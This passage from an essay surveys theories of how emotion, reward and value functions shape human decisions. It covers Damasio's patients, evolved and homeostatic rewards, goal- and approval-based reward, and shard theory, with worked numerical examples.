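An emotion can play at least three roles in a learning system. For example, a cook's hunger signals a need and makes a meal worth +10 instead of perhaps +2. Her eagerness as she smells the stew reflects a value, because she is predicting a reward she does not yet have. Her disappointment when she finds the stew burnt reflects a negative prediction error.

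Carruthers (2023) argues in *On Valence* that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling represents how good or bad something is. The feeling is distinct from the error signal, which arises when an outcome feels better or worse than expected. Fear of an approaching bear depends on the bear, unlike hunger, which depends partly on the state of the body. Carruthers also separates the unpleasantness of fear from the urge to run, which he thinks the brain produces directly from its assessment of the danger. Moods may work differently. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* treats them as the accumulated effect of many unexpected outcomes, which is closer to a running total of errors than to a prediction about any one thing.

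These distinctions matter for the study of brain damage. A person who lost all signals of need would have no reason to prefer a meal to an empty plate. Without prediction errors, a person could still act on values they had already learned but couldn't correct them. Someone who had no values could react to outcomes but not look forward to them.

### Patients who decide badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region whose activity most consistently tracks how much people will pay for things. His best-known patient, whom he called Elliot, had part of his frontal lobes removed along with a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he described his own misfortunes without apparent feeling, lost his job and his savings, and could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some papers. Damasio proposed that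 the brain normally marks options with bodily feelings learned from earlier outcomes, which steer people away from bad choices before they have reasoned them through. These feelings, which he called *somatic markers*, are a kind of stored value in reinforcement-learning terms.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this idea in the 1990s with what became known as the Iowa gambling task. Players draw cards from four decks. In two of the decks, each card pays $100, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in losses, so the average card loses $25. In the other two, each card pays $50, but every ten cards bring $250 in losses, so the average card gains $25. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, while the patients kept drawing from the worse ones. Healthy players also began to sweat slightly before they drew from a bad deck. The patients did not, although they did sweat after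 wins and losses. Damasio took this to mean that the patients could still feel an outcome but had lost the feeling that should have warned them of it.

Critics have questioned both parts of this reading. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they started to choose well. Conscious knowledge could therefore have guided their choices without sweat or gut feelings. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to learn to prefer them and then change course. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage chose about as well as healthy people, so they could still predict which deck was better. Their trouble seems to have been with revising a value that had become wrong.

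Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a case like Elliot's in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published the transcript as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that the human value function may be "modulated by emotions in some important way" that evolution has built in.

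The clinical evidence supports part of this claim. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can severely impair a person's everyday decisions and blunt their feelings while leaving their test scores intact. But the damage could cause both problems separately, so the blunted feelings may not cause the bad decisions. The patients in the gambling task also hadn't lost all emotion, since they still reacted to wins and losses. These cases can't show that evolution fixed the link between feelings and decisions, because the patients were adults when they were tested and Damasio's somatic markers are largely learned.

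Sutskever also said in the interview that a value function makes learning more efficient, but that a learner could do everything without one, only more slowly. That describes a critic that only trains the actor. A man who lost only his critic would learn slowly, but he would keep his old habits and could still put on his socks. The case is evidence about the value function only if people also use their values when they choose, as claim (b) says.

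## What plays the part of reward in people

A value function predicts reward, so it can't model a person's values until someone specifies what the reward is. The +10 that the cook got for eating in the vegetables example was an assumption. No one assigns such numbers to a real cook, and researchers disagree about what takes their place. Candidates include evolved signals in the brain, bodily needs, a person's own goals and other people's approval.

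Three cases help compare these answers. A parent gets up at night to sit with a sick child. A mathematician spends years on a problem with no practical use. A healthy person refuses to press a button that would send reward signals to their brain for the rest of their life.

The button is the most difficult case. Suppose it delivers a signal of 10 at every step, while ordinary life brings an average of 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a life at the button is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, and an ordinary life is worth 20. An agent that maximises the signal and knows how the button works should press it. Yet people regard similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling through bad news, as unhealthy, and de Font-Reaulx points out that they can resist it when they reflect.

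### Rewards that evolution selected

An animal that felt rewarded only when it had surviving offspring would learn almost nothing in time to have any. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask what reward function a learning animal should be born with instead. They start from a fitness function, F, which scores a whole life, and look for the reward function r that leads to the highest average score:

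r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life, in which the agent learns from the rewards computed by r. The average is over all the environments the agent might be born into. The agent never learns from F directly, so a reward function is good only if it leads the agent to learn useful things.

In the best-known simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a small grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. In one version, there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent's fitness cannot rise during the first half of its life. They tried 54,000 reward functions.

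| Situation | Best reward function found | Best one that rewards only eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry otherwise | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best reward function, a hungry agent gets slightly more reward for opening a box, even an empty one. It therefore plays with the boxes when it is young and learns how to reach them. When food appears, it eats at close to its full rate from the start, while an agent with the other reward function still has to learn that boxes lead to food.

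*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, adds a simulated bird that searches three corridors for a worm. The bird can't see the worm until reaching it, and each time it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating caught 1.1 worms on average, because it kept expecting food where it had found some before and got stuck. A bird that moved at random caught 60.5. A bird with the best reward function, which gave some reward for eating but much more for doing things the bird had not done recently, caught 408.7.

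These rewards help because the agents are limited. The first agent doesn't live long enough to learn everything from food alone, and the bird's picture of its world is wrong. Singh and colleagues quote two economists, Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that someone who fully understood the world would leave more descendants by simply wanting descendants. The simulations show why evolution could have made play rewarding, but they don't show that it did.

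There is separate evidence that curiosity is a primary reward. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, or cross an electrified grid to reach it, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Children start to explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food, and exploration stays attractive even when no food follows. If its appeal were learned from food, it would gradually fade, as the appeal of a light paired with juice does when the juice stops coming.

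Evolved rewards explain the parent fairly easily. A child's survival matters directly to the parent's fitness, so selection would have favoured parents who found a child's distress unpleasant and its recovery rewarding. The mathematician is harder to explain. The bird's reward would draw her away from whatever she had just been doing, but she returns to the same problem every morning. She would need a reward for something like progress, which is plausible, but these simulations did not test it. Evolved rewards give no reason to refuse the button, because they are stand-ins for reproductive success, and an agent that maximises a stand-in has no reason to care what it stands for.

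### Reward as the relief of a need

A fixed reward for food also fails to explain why the same meal is welcome at noon and unpleasant after a large lunch. In Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, reward depends on the state of the body. Each bodily quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a *set point*, its ideal level. The animal's *drive*, D, measures how far the body is from its set points, and reward is the fall in drive:

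reward = D(before) − D(after)

If only one quantity matters, drive can be the squared distance from the set point. The table shows the reward for a meal that raises the level by 10 when the set point is 100.

| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The meal gives no reward at 95 because it takes the animal as far above the set point as it had been below, and at 100 it is a punishment.

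For several needs, Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula, in which a strong need can make other rewards less attractive. One version calculates drive by raising each distance from a set point to the fourth power, adding the results and taking the square root. For a single need this again gives the squared distance, so a meal at level 60 still earns a reward of 700. If the animal is also 40 below its set point for water, the same meal reduces drive from about 2,263 to 1,836, a reward of only 427. This fits experiments in which one need suppresses another, as when hunger reduces sexual behaviour.

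Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises such rewards also keeps its body stable, provided that it discounts the future. Write D₀ for the drive now, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is then

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets more reward by keeping the later drives small. Suppose an animal at level 60 can eat its way to 100 at once, or first sink to 40 and then eat its way to 100. The first plan yields 1,600. The second yields −2,000 and then +3,600, which also adds up to 1,600 without discounting. With γ = 0.9, the second plan yields only −2,000 + 0.9 × 3,600 = 1,240, so the animal eats now. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount at all, although the argument doesn't determine how steeply they should.

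A much older version of the theory could not explain why food injected into a vein relieves hunger but is not rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food will help, and computes the reward from this estimate before digestion begins. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals worked for water in the mouth but not for water that went straight to the stomach, although the total amount they wanted depended on all the water they had received by either route. The theory explains the appeal of saccharin as an overestimate, since saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories. The proof therefore holds only if the brain's estimates are right on average.

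Need-based reward could supply the positive reward that was missing from the account of the salt-deprived rats, who had only ever disliked the taste. But animals don't always adjust so quickly. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry. When they were full, they pressed just as much if no food came. They stopped only after they had eaten some of the food while full. It seems these rats had to learn that food is worth less on a full stomach. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's condition.

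### Combining several rewards

*Reward Bases* proposes that the brain weights separate values by current need. If so, that would partly answer the earlier question of where the weights come from, at least for food and water. But *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) shows that simply adding up the separate values can go wrong.

In their example, an animal that wants two juices equally chooses left or right, then chooses again. The amounts below are invented but lead to the same values as theirs.

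| Route | Juice 1 | Juice 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then first option | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Left, then second option | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Right, then first option | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Right, then second option | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The animal should go right, because the best it can do there is 4.5, compared with 3.5 on the left. But a predictor of juice 1 alone gives left a value of 7, and a predictor of juice 2 alone gives it a value of 3, for an average of 5. For right, the two values are 1 and 9, which also average 5, so the animal has no preference. Each value is calculated as if the second choice will be the best one for that juice, but the animal can make that choice only once.

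If the predictors instead learn from what the animal actually does, the value of juice 1 becomes unreliable whenever the animal spends a long time pursuing juice 2. Mahajan and Seymour address this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the animal departs from a default policy, which can be its usual behaviour. They also replace the best option's value with a smooth average that gives better options more weight. In a simulated building with four rooms and three goals whose importance kept changing, their learner collected more reward than the alternatives they tried. But the guarantee that the combined values are correct applies when the rewards are combined by the same kind of smooth average, and it is not known whether the brain does this.

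Even with a good way of combining needs, the theory doesn't easily explain the parent, who gets cold and tired without any benefit to their own body. One could add the child's health to the quantities with set points, but the theory would then no longer be about regulating one's own body. The theory also doesn't easily explain the mathematician when she is well fed and warm. Her drive is then 0, and since the discounted sum of rewards can never exceed D₀, the best value available to her is also 0. Unless curiosity is a need as well, nothing could be better for her than staying as she is.

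The theory gives a reason to think pressing the button is a mistake. The signals would relieve no need, just as saccharin provides no energy. Animals still drink saccharin, though, so the theory explains why someone should refuse the button but not how they manage to.

### Goals that make outcomes rewarding

Juechems and Summerfield proposed in 2019 that people are rewarded for getting closer to a goal, much as animals in Keramati and Gutkin's model are rewarded for getting closer to a set point. The goal can be almost anything, such as a proof for a mathematician or a healthy child for a parent, and the person may have only just adopted it.

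Experiments show that an arbitrary goal can partly serve as a reward. In *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) gave people abstract images as goals. Each image was a goal only once, so it could not have become rewarding through repeated pairing with money or food. People still learned which actions led to the goal images, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopamine-related circuits.

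An earlier summary of this research, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reports that people learned in similar ways from goals and from familiar rewards. Their learning from goals also correlated with a separate measure of executive function, the mental abilities people use to hold on to a task and control their behaviour. Collins, who took part in the study, thinks working memory helps to define what counts as a reward when people pursue something they have never experienced. In 2023 Molinaro and Collins proposed a learning model that adds an internal signal for reaching a goal to the external payout. The model explained at least as well as range adaptation why people can value the same payout more in one context than in another.

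However, someone who learns from a goal image may not value it for its own sake. Rigoli points out that participants in any laboratory task may follow instructions to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter. The image would then be a means to some other reward. The brain scans can't rule this out, because a predictor of reward also produces reward-like signals.

Goals give the most natural explanation of why someone would refuse the button. It would not cure the child or prove the theorem, so a person who wants these things has no reason to press it. But de Font-Reaulx objects that treating goals as the reward leads to a regress. People acquire many of their goals, presumably by learning, and a reinforcement learner needs a reward before it can learn, so something else must have guided them to those goals. He also doubts that calories and a proof of the Goldbach conjecture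 could play the same role in the mind.

Rigoli tries to explain how something can start as a means and become an end. In a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats ill after they drank the sugar water. Later, the rats pressed a lever that produced the cue, although they no longer had a reason to want the sugar water. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself and had entered the reward function.

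But the TD rule can explain the same result without any new reward. If the cue still has a stored value of 0.9, the first press of the lever produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, which is enough to train the rat to press. Rigoli notes that such cues gradually lose their power when no primary reward follows, as we would expect if they only predicted reward. A cue the rat valued for its own sake need not lose its power. However, Rigoli also cites research suggesting that people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them. He thinks people also adopt ends by imitation, which could explain how a student comes to care about a teacher's problem before solving anything. But imitation only partly explains where ends come from, because it still needs some innate motive that makes the teacher worth copying.

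### Approval and elaborate innate rewards

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks one such motive is the approval of other people. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he suggests that the brain has an innate "Approval Reward". It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other and one seems pleased or displeased with the other. It also occurs, more weakly, when someone imagines what a friend or a person they admire would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day and is the source of pride.

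Evolution could not have specified in advance who or what a modern person would admire. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, such as the cortex and the striatum, and a mostly innate part, such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem, that supplies rewards and reflexes. He proposes that some circuits in the learning part learn to predict the innate part's next reaction. For example, a small dark thing skittering towards someone makes them flinch without any learning. A circuit that learns to predict the flinch will come to use the concept of a spider as a clue. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" activate the concept, the circuit predicts a flinch, and the innate part reacts. Embarrassment in front of a famous scientist could arise similarly from simpler reactions to other people.

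In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains why such predictions should affect the reward and not just the value function. Suppose only the sight of a spider were unpleasant. Someone who closed their eyes would then receive no more punishment, and under the TD rule they would learn that a spider they can't see is harmless. If the thought of a nearby spider also produces a negative reward, they will keep avoiding the spider. The same mechanism would let a thought alone reward a person, as when they realise an hour after a conversation that someone had complimented them.

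This hypothesis offers an explanation of how predictions that cover only seconds could support plans that last for decades, a question that dopamine recordings left open. Byrnes imagines an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she wants to become a doctor in 15 years. He doubts that a discount factor very close to 1 could explain her choice, since she has never been a doctor and can't have learned from experience how rewarding it is. Instead, she feels proud of her plan today. Likewise, someone saving for a car gives up pleasures now but can immediately enjoy being a person who saves.

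If that is right, though, the reward that keeps the student working is approval rather than being a doctor. Byrnes accepts something close to this. He thinks the desires people endorse are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols, while most other rewards produce what people call urges. This would explain why someone can want sweets and wish they didn't. But people also keep values that everyone around them despises. Byrnes could reply that they are imagining the approval of someone else, such as a hero or a future reader. With so many possible admirers, it is hard to find a case that would count against his view.

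Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, defends the more general idea in Asterisk that evolution put much of its work into the brain's reward functions. He points to several findings:

- A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.
- Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus through which isolation becomes unpleasant and makes mice seek company.
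- In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, which the young bird has memorised. When the bird sings to a possible mate, this error signal weakens.
- Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre.

The songbirds are the best evidence that rewards can depend on something an animal has learned, since no bird is born knowing its tutor's song. The loneliness circuit suggests that company can be a need in itself, which would extend Keramati and Gutkin's theory beyond food and temperature. Rigoli adds that very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and cooperate with adults without being taught to. But none of this is direct evidence for Approval Reward, especially not for a reward from imagined approval. The number of cell types in the hypothalamus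 shows that the region is complex, but the complexity might serve reflexes or hormones. Marblestone told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that the theory is "very speculative", and Byrnes says that nobody has worked out all the details of Approval Reward in humans.

Approval can explain why a parent is proud of being a good parent, but most parents would get up for a sick child even if no one ever knew. Byrnes explains this with a different innate reward, "Sympathy Reward", which depends on whether a person believes that someone they care about is happy or suffering, even someone far away. The mathematician may work partly for her colleagues' admiration, and Byrnes can add curiosity as another innate drive. With enough innate rewards, one can describe nearly any motive, so the list is informative only if there is independent evidence for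 each item.

Byrnes's argument about the button draws on the example of highly addictive drugs, which many people avoid because they don't want to become addicted. Such a drug would be rewarding if they took it, but they choose by their value function, which assigns a low value to taking it. Some people also change their own rewards. People with a drinking problem may take disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, and people addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks opioids' effects.

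This shows how a learner that chooses by predicted reward can turn down a real reward. But if the value function is supposed to predict reward, the person who refuses the button has predicted badly, and one press would start to correct the error. The explanation works for someone who doesn't know what the button does, but someone who knows exactly what signals it would send, and works out its value when choosing, should arrive at 100. If that person still refuses, the signal can't be all they are trying to obtain.

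### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's 2026 proposal starts from this gap. In the standard theory, reward is both the signal the agent learns from and the thing it is trying to get. He thinks that in people these are different. The signal comes from simple innate mechanisms, but the mind treats it as evidence about something else, which he calls *basic value*. The value function predicts basic value, not the signal.

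He compares this with vision. Light on the retina helps the brain judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object, not the retina. In the same way, a parent's relief when a fever breaks would be evidence that the child's health matters, not what the parent was after. Other evidence can count too. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even without tasting it again.

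In the formal version, a hidden quantity θ (theta) determines the basic value u of each step. The agent can't observe θ. It receives observations, including reward signals, and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that some activity has a basic value of 10 and a 90% chance that it has none, so its estimate is 0.1 × 10 = 1. A reward signal follows the activity 90% of the time if the activity is valuable and 10% of the time if it isn't. After one signal, the probability that it is valuable rises to

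(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

and the estimate rises to 5. A button that sends a signal regardless of what pressing it is worth is different. The signal is then certain in either case, the probability stays at 10% and the estimate stays at 1. Pressing the button again and again would provide no further evidence, so the agent has no reason to do it.

This also offers a solution to the regress of goals. A person can adopt and abandon many goals over a lifetime, but on de Font-Reaulx's account the underlying target stays the same and only the person's estimates of what has basic value change. The mathematician might lose interest in her problem because she now thinks it less valuable, not because her reward function has changed. He concludes that the usual division between terminal and instrumental value is too simple, because every motive is meant to track expected basic value.

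A brain need not apply Bayes' rule for the idea to work. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary TD learning can reach the right values if it uses the observation, o, in place of reward:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[o + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Given the usual technical assumptions of TD learning, it is enough for the signal to be correct on average for each kind of step, so that the expected o equals the basic value u. If a meal has a basic value of 5 and the signal is 3 half the time and 7 the other half, the learner will still settle on 5.

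This kind of learning fails if the signal is consistently wrong in one direction. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose true target is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of −2 but produces a signal of 8. Eating more doughnuts will only make the learner more certain that their value is 8. The button causes the same failure because its signal is unrelated to basic value, so a TD learner that presses it will learn to value it highly. The agent that refuses the button therefore has to know where the signal comes from and discount it, which the TD rule alone can't do. The doughnut label has a similar limitation, since reading "600 calories" lowers the doughnut's estimated value only for someone who already believes that calories bear on what is valuable. The theory has to explain where these beliefs come from, much as the goal-based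 view has to explain where goals come from.

It is also unclear what the signals are right or wrong about. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value is whatever quantity regulates motivation in the mind, and that this quantity need not exist outside the mind. He imagines Kurt, who tries to make his life as holy as possible. Psychologists could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. But the convergence result assumes that θ has a true value and that the signals are correct about it on average. If there is no fact about what is holy, Kurt's feelings can't be correct on average, and his estimates have no true value to converge on. The comparison with vision is weakest here, because a person can check a judgement of distance by reaching out, and it is hard to see what would provide a similar check on basic value.

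## Are human values the brain's value function?

Claim (c) says that human values are the brain's predictions of reward. Even if researchers agreed on what plays the part of reward in people, they would still need to specify where in the mind those predictions are and what they are attached to. Some defenders of the claim attach them to lasting concepts and others to passing thoughts. Their main rivals think a value is instead a learned push towards certain decisions, which would make it part of the policy.

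### Concepts that carry a feeling

Sotala objects that preferences in the economists' sense leave out most of what matters about values. They can't represent someone who craves a drug and wishes he didn't, an example that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. They also don't capture whether people enjoy what they choose or explain how values change.

Bare preferences also give no guidance in new circumstances. American law once held that a landowner controlled all the space above the land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change made sense because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A bare preference for unlimited ownership could not have led anyone to that compromise, because it doesn't include the reasons for wanting to own the air.

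Sotala's own definition starts with how a learner forms concepts. Suppose one situation brings a reward, and four others are each a single action away from it. The learner would benefit from having one concept for those four and storing it close to the concept of the rewarding situation. Sotala finds some support in a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, the program represented screens with similar values in similar ways, even when the screens looked different. But that program learned only from the score, whereas people also form concepts to talk, explain and predict.

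On Sotala's account, human values are concepts that cover situations in which a person has received rewards, and the brain encodes the worth of these concepts at least partly as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. In a 1996 survey of American adults, people's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, independently of their general worldview. Sotala would expect this, although people may also feel good about a technology because they have decided to support it.

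The feeling can spread from one concept to another. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion on which a friend might suggest one. TD learning produces this pattern. If the person expects the occasion to lead to an invitation, the invitation to the zoo, and the zoo to a snake, with meeting a snake counting as −10 and γ set to 0.9, then the zoo gets a value of −9, the invitation −8.1 and the occasion about −7.3.

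Sotala identifies values with liking rather than wanting, because he thinks wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion more than a value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. It creates a difficulty for his definition if Redish is right that value corresponds to wanting, because liking would then fit the value function less well than wanting does.

He also admits that the definition is too vague to yield new predictions. For example, it would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian moral judgements. He concedes that it doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, the same complaint he made about preferences.

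### A number for each thought

In *Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes attaches the number to the current thought, which is much more short-lived. He calls it *valence*, a signal in the brain that determines whether the thought stays or gives way to another. If the thought "I'm gonna get up" has positive valence, it stays, and he probably gets up. If it has negative valence, another thought replaces it, probably one that involves staying in bed.

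The signal attaches to a thought, not to the situation the thought describes. The thought "I will go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may be attractive, while "I will go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" is not, even though both describe the same trip.

Valence combines reward and value. When a hungry person starts to eat, an innate drive directly gives the current thought a positive valence, which works like a reward. When no innate drive is active, as when someone puzzles over a mathematical problem, the brain relies on a guess learned from the valence of similar past thoughts, and this guess works like a value.

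Byrnes thinks learning also happens between one thought and the next. Suppose the resolution has a valence of +6 and the noise −4, with a learning rate of 0.1, no discounting and no innate reward. When the thought of the resolution leads to the thought of the noise, the resolution's valence changes by 0.1 × (−4 − 6) = −1, to +5. When the person's mind returns to the resolution, the noise's valence changes by 0.1 × (5 + 4) = +0.9, to −3.1. The resolution has become less motivating and the noise less repellent, although the person hasn't gone to a gym. It is hard to see the new valences as better forecasts of reward.

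Byrnes and Sotala also disagree about how a concept's valence relates to a person's values. Byrnes tends to agree with a friend on specific questions of economic policy, but "capitalism" has a positive valence for Byrnes and a strongly negative one for the friend. He concludes that a concept's valence is only a rule of thumb for judging plans that involve it. Under Sotala's definition, however, the two friends would have opposite values.

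Byrnes does not call valence a person's values, although it is close to a value function. He would identify someone's values by asking them and writing down the answer. A person can therefore have "being a good friend" among their values and still be a bad friend. Byrnes would doubt the answer only if the person felt no guilt about failing and neither denied nor excused it. So he accepts much of claim (b), that people choose by such numbers, but does not accept (c) as a definition.

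Herd comes closest to (c) in its plain form, since he thinks human preferences are the critic's estimates. On the extreme version of his view, thinking of freedom triggers a release of dopamine in someone who values it. He compares people to chess players, who look a few moves ahead and then judge the position without playing the game to its end. Similarly, a person can judge a plan without tracing it to food or warmth.

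This raises a problem, because a brain that could reward itself by thinking about freedom might never do anything else. Herd replies that the critic can learn to distinguish imagining something from planning it, and that real rewards have a stronger influence than imagined ones. Someone who daydreams about meat all afternoon will be hungry by evening, and the critic will learn from that. The reply works well for meat but is less convincing for freedom, since no definite bodily need goes unmet when a person only dreams of it.

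### What philosophers mean by valuation

Several philosophers have developed related views, but most defend something weaker than (c). Chandra Sripada's "valuationism" (2025), as de Font-Reaulx summarises it, is the view that minds contain simple representations of value that are not concepts. Sotala, by contrast, thinks a value is a concept with a feeling attached.

Julia Haas argues that valuation is a mental capacity in its own right. On her account, the brain assigns reward and value to things in order to select among them. It does this according to the person's goals and circumstances, below the level at which the person thinks or decides. She applies the idea to moral judgement, and in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (2018) she uses the neuroscience of decision-making to explain why people act against their better judgement. If she is right, evaluation occurs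 throughout the mind, but it doesn't follow that "honesty" in a person's list of values names one of these evaluations.

Carruthers holds that pleasure and displeasure represent value, much as a rough sense of quantity represents how many things there are. The rival view, imperativism, treats them more like commands to get more or less of something. This disagreement resembles the distinction between values and policies in reinforcement learning. If pleasure and displeasure represent value, they can be inaccurate, as predictions can, whereas a command can be unwise but not false.

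Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder identify desires with states of the brain's reward system. On their theory, wanting something for its own sake means the brain treats it as a reward. That puts a person's most basic desires in the reward function, so a value function would contain only what the brain has learned about how to satisfy them.

### Values as learned influences on decisions

The main alternative is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. A *shard* is an influence on decisions that experience has strengthened and that becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell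 a joke. After many such occasions, the person has a friendship shard, which in relevant situations favours plans that involve friends.

When several shards are active, each "bids" for some plans and against others. In Pope's example, a child learns not to steal, and years later reads about utilitarianism, which might recommend robbing a bank to help the poor. The shard against stealing can prevent the person from adopting utilitarianism, restrict it to questions such as which charity to support, or favour a version with a rule against theft. The person's final values therefore depend on the order in which they learned the two principles.

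Some biological evidence supports bidding. In lampreys, separate brain regions for fleeing, mating and tracking prey send competing signals to the striatum, which lets the region with the strongest signal control the muscles. But biologists describe each signal's strength as a measure of how valuable the behaviour appears at the moment, so the example fits a value account at least as well.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a learner trained by reward does not necessarily seek reward. For example, when someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". If the person wasn't thinking about reward, the reward strengthens no thoughts about reward. A person who thought "this pizza is going to be so rewarding"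 might gradually come to care about the reward itself, but Turner expects other concerns to form first.

He responds to the mathematical proofs that some learners end up with the reward-maximising policy. If taking cocaine on the other side of the world is extremely rewarding, a learner that keeps updating every state will eventually assign a high value to each step of the journey there. But this requires the learner to explore every option, and people don't have to try cocaine. By the time they understand what it would do to them, they care about other things that it would threaten.

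Turner concedes that people care about pleasure. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. He also limits the argument to learners that train a policy directly and don't plan, but people often plan. He has since weakened the argument as it applies to language models, because they already know what "reward" means when their reinforcement learning begins. He thinks it still applies to people, who value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

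Even where Turner's argument works, it is weaker evidence against (c) than it may seem, because a value learner doesn't have to think about reward either. Its critic can assign 8 to "pizza with friends" without any concept of reward, and the learner will then pursue pizza and friends. The argument refutes the idea that people must be seeking a signal in their own brains, but it doesn't settle whether their attachment to friends is a forecast of reward or a trained tendency.

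Others doubt that shards explain enough of human thought. A contributor to *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* thinks the theory is right about very basic learners but suspects that larger, more complex ones may develop higher-level goals. Another objection is that political attitudes are partly heritable, although genes can hardly contain the concept of a political party. Turner replies that genes can affect how easily different parts of the brain learn, which may also be how they affect mathematical ability.

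### Values learned from language

Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning, gives reward a smaller role than Sotala, who holds that rewards help determine which concepts a person forms. Millidge proposes that people acquire concepts such as "fairness" from their culture, mainly by learning to predict what those around them say and do, before reward has much influence. Parents and peers then approve of some of these concepts, and the reward system attaches positive or negative valence to the concepts.

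Millidge thinks this matters most for people whose basic needs are met. They get few strong rewards from food or safety, so reward gives them little guidance. They ask, in effect, "what should I do?", and the brain produces a plan that fits their idea of a good parent or a loyal citizen. It can do this the way it completes a sentence, without estimating how much reward the plan will bring.

He also has an explanation for why unrelated political opinions go together. If someone approves of policy A and keeps hearing it mentioned with policy B, the brain stores the two concepts closer together, and approval of A spreads to B even if no reward ever follows B.

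Millidge describes his account as speculative, and one of its main premises, that well-fed people are short of rewards, is open to dispute. If Byrnes is right about innate social rewards, these people are not short of rewards, and their culture may influence them largely by determining what earns approval. The two accounts differ on how a concept acquires a valence when a person has often heard it but nobody has ever praised or condemned it. Millidge can explain the valence as coming from neighbouring concepts, while Byrnes would have to trace it back to an innate drive through a longer chain of thoughts.

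### An addict who wants not to want

A smoker wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. If his values are his predictions of reward, he seems to value the cigarette, but he would deny that he does.

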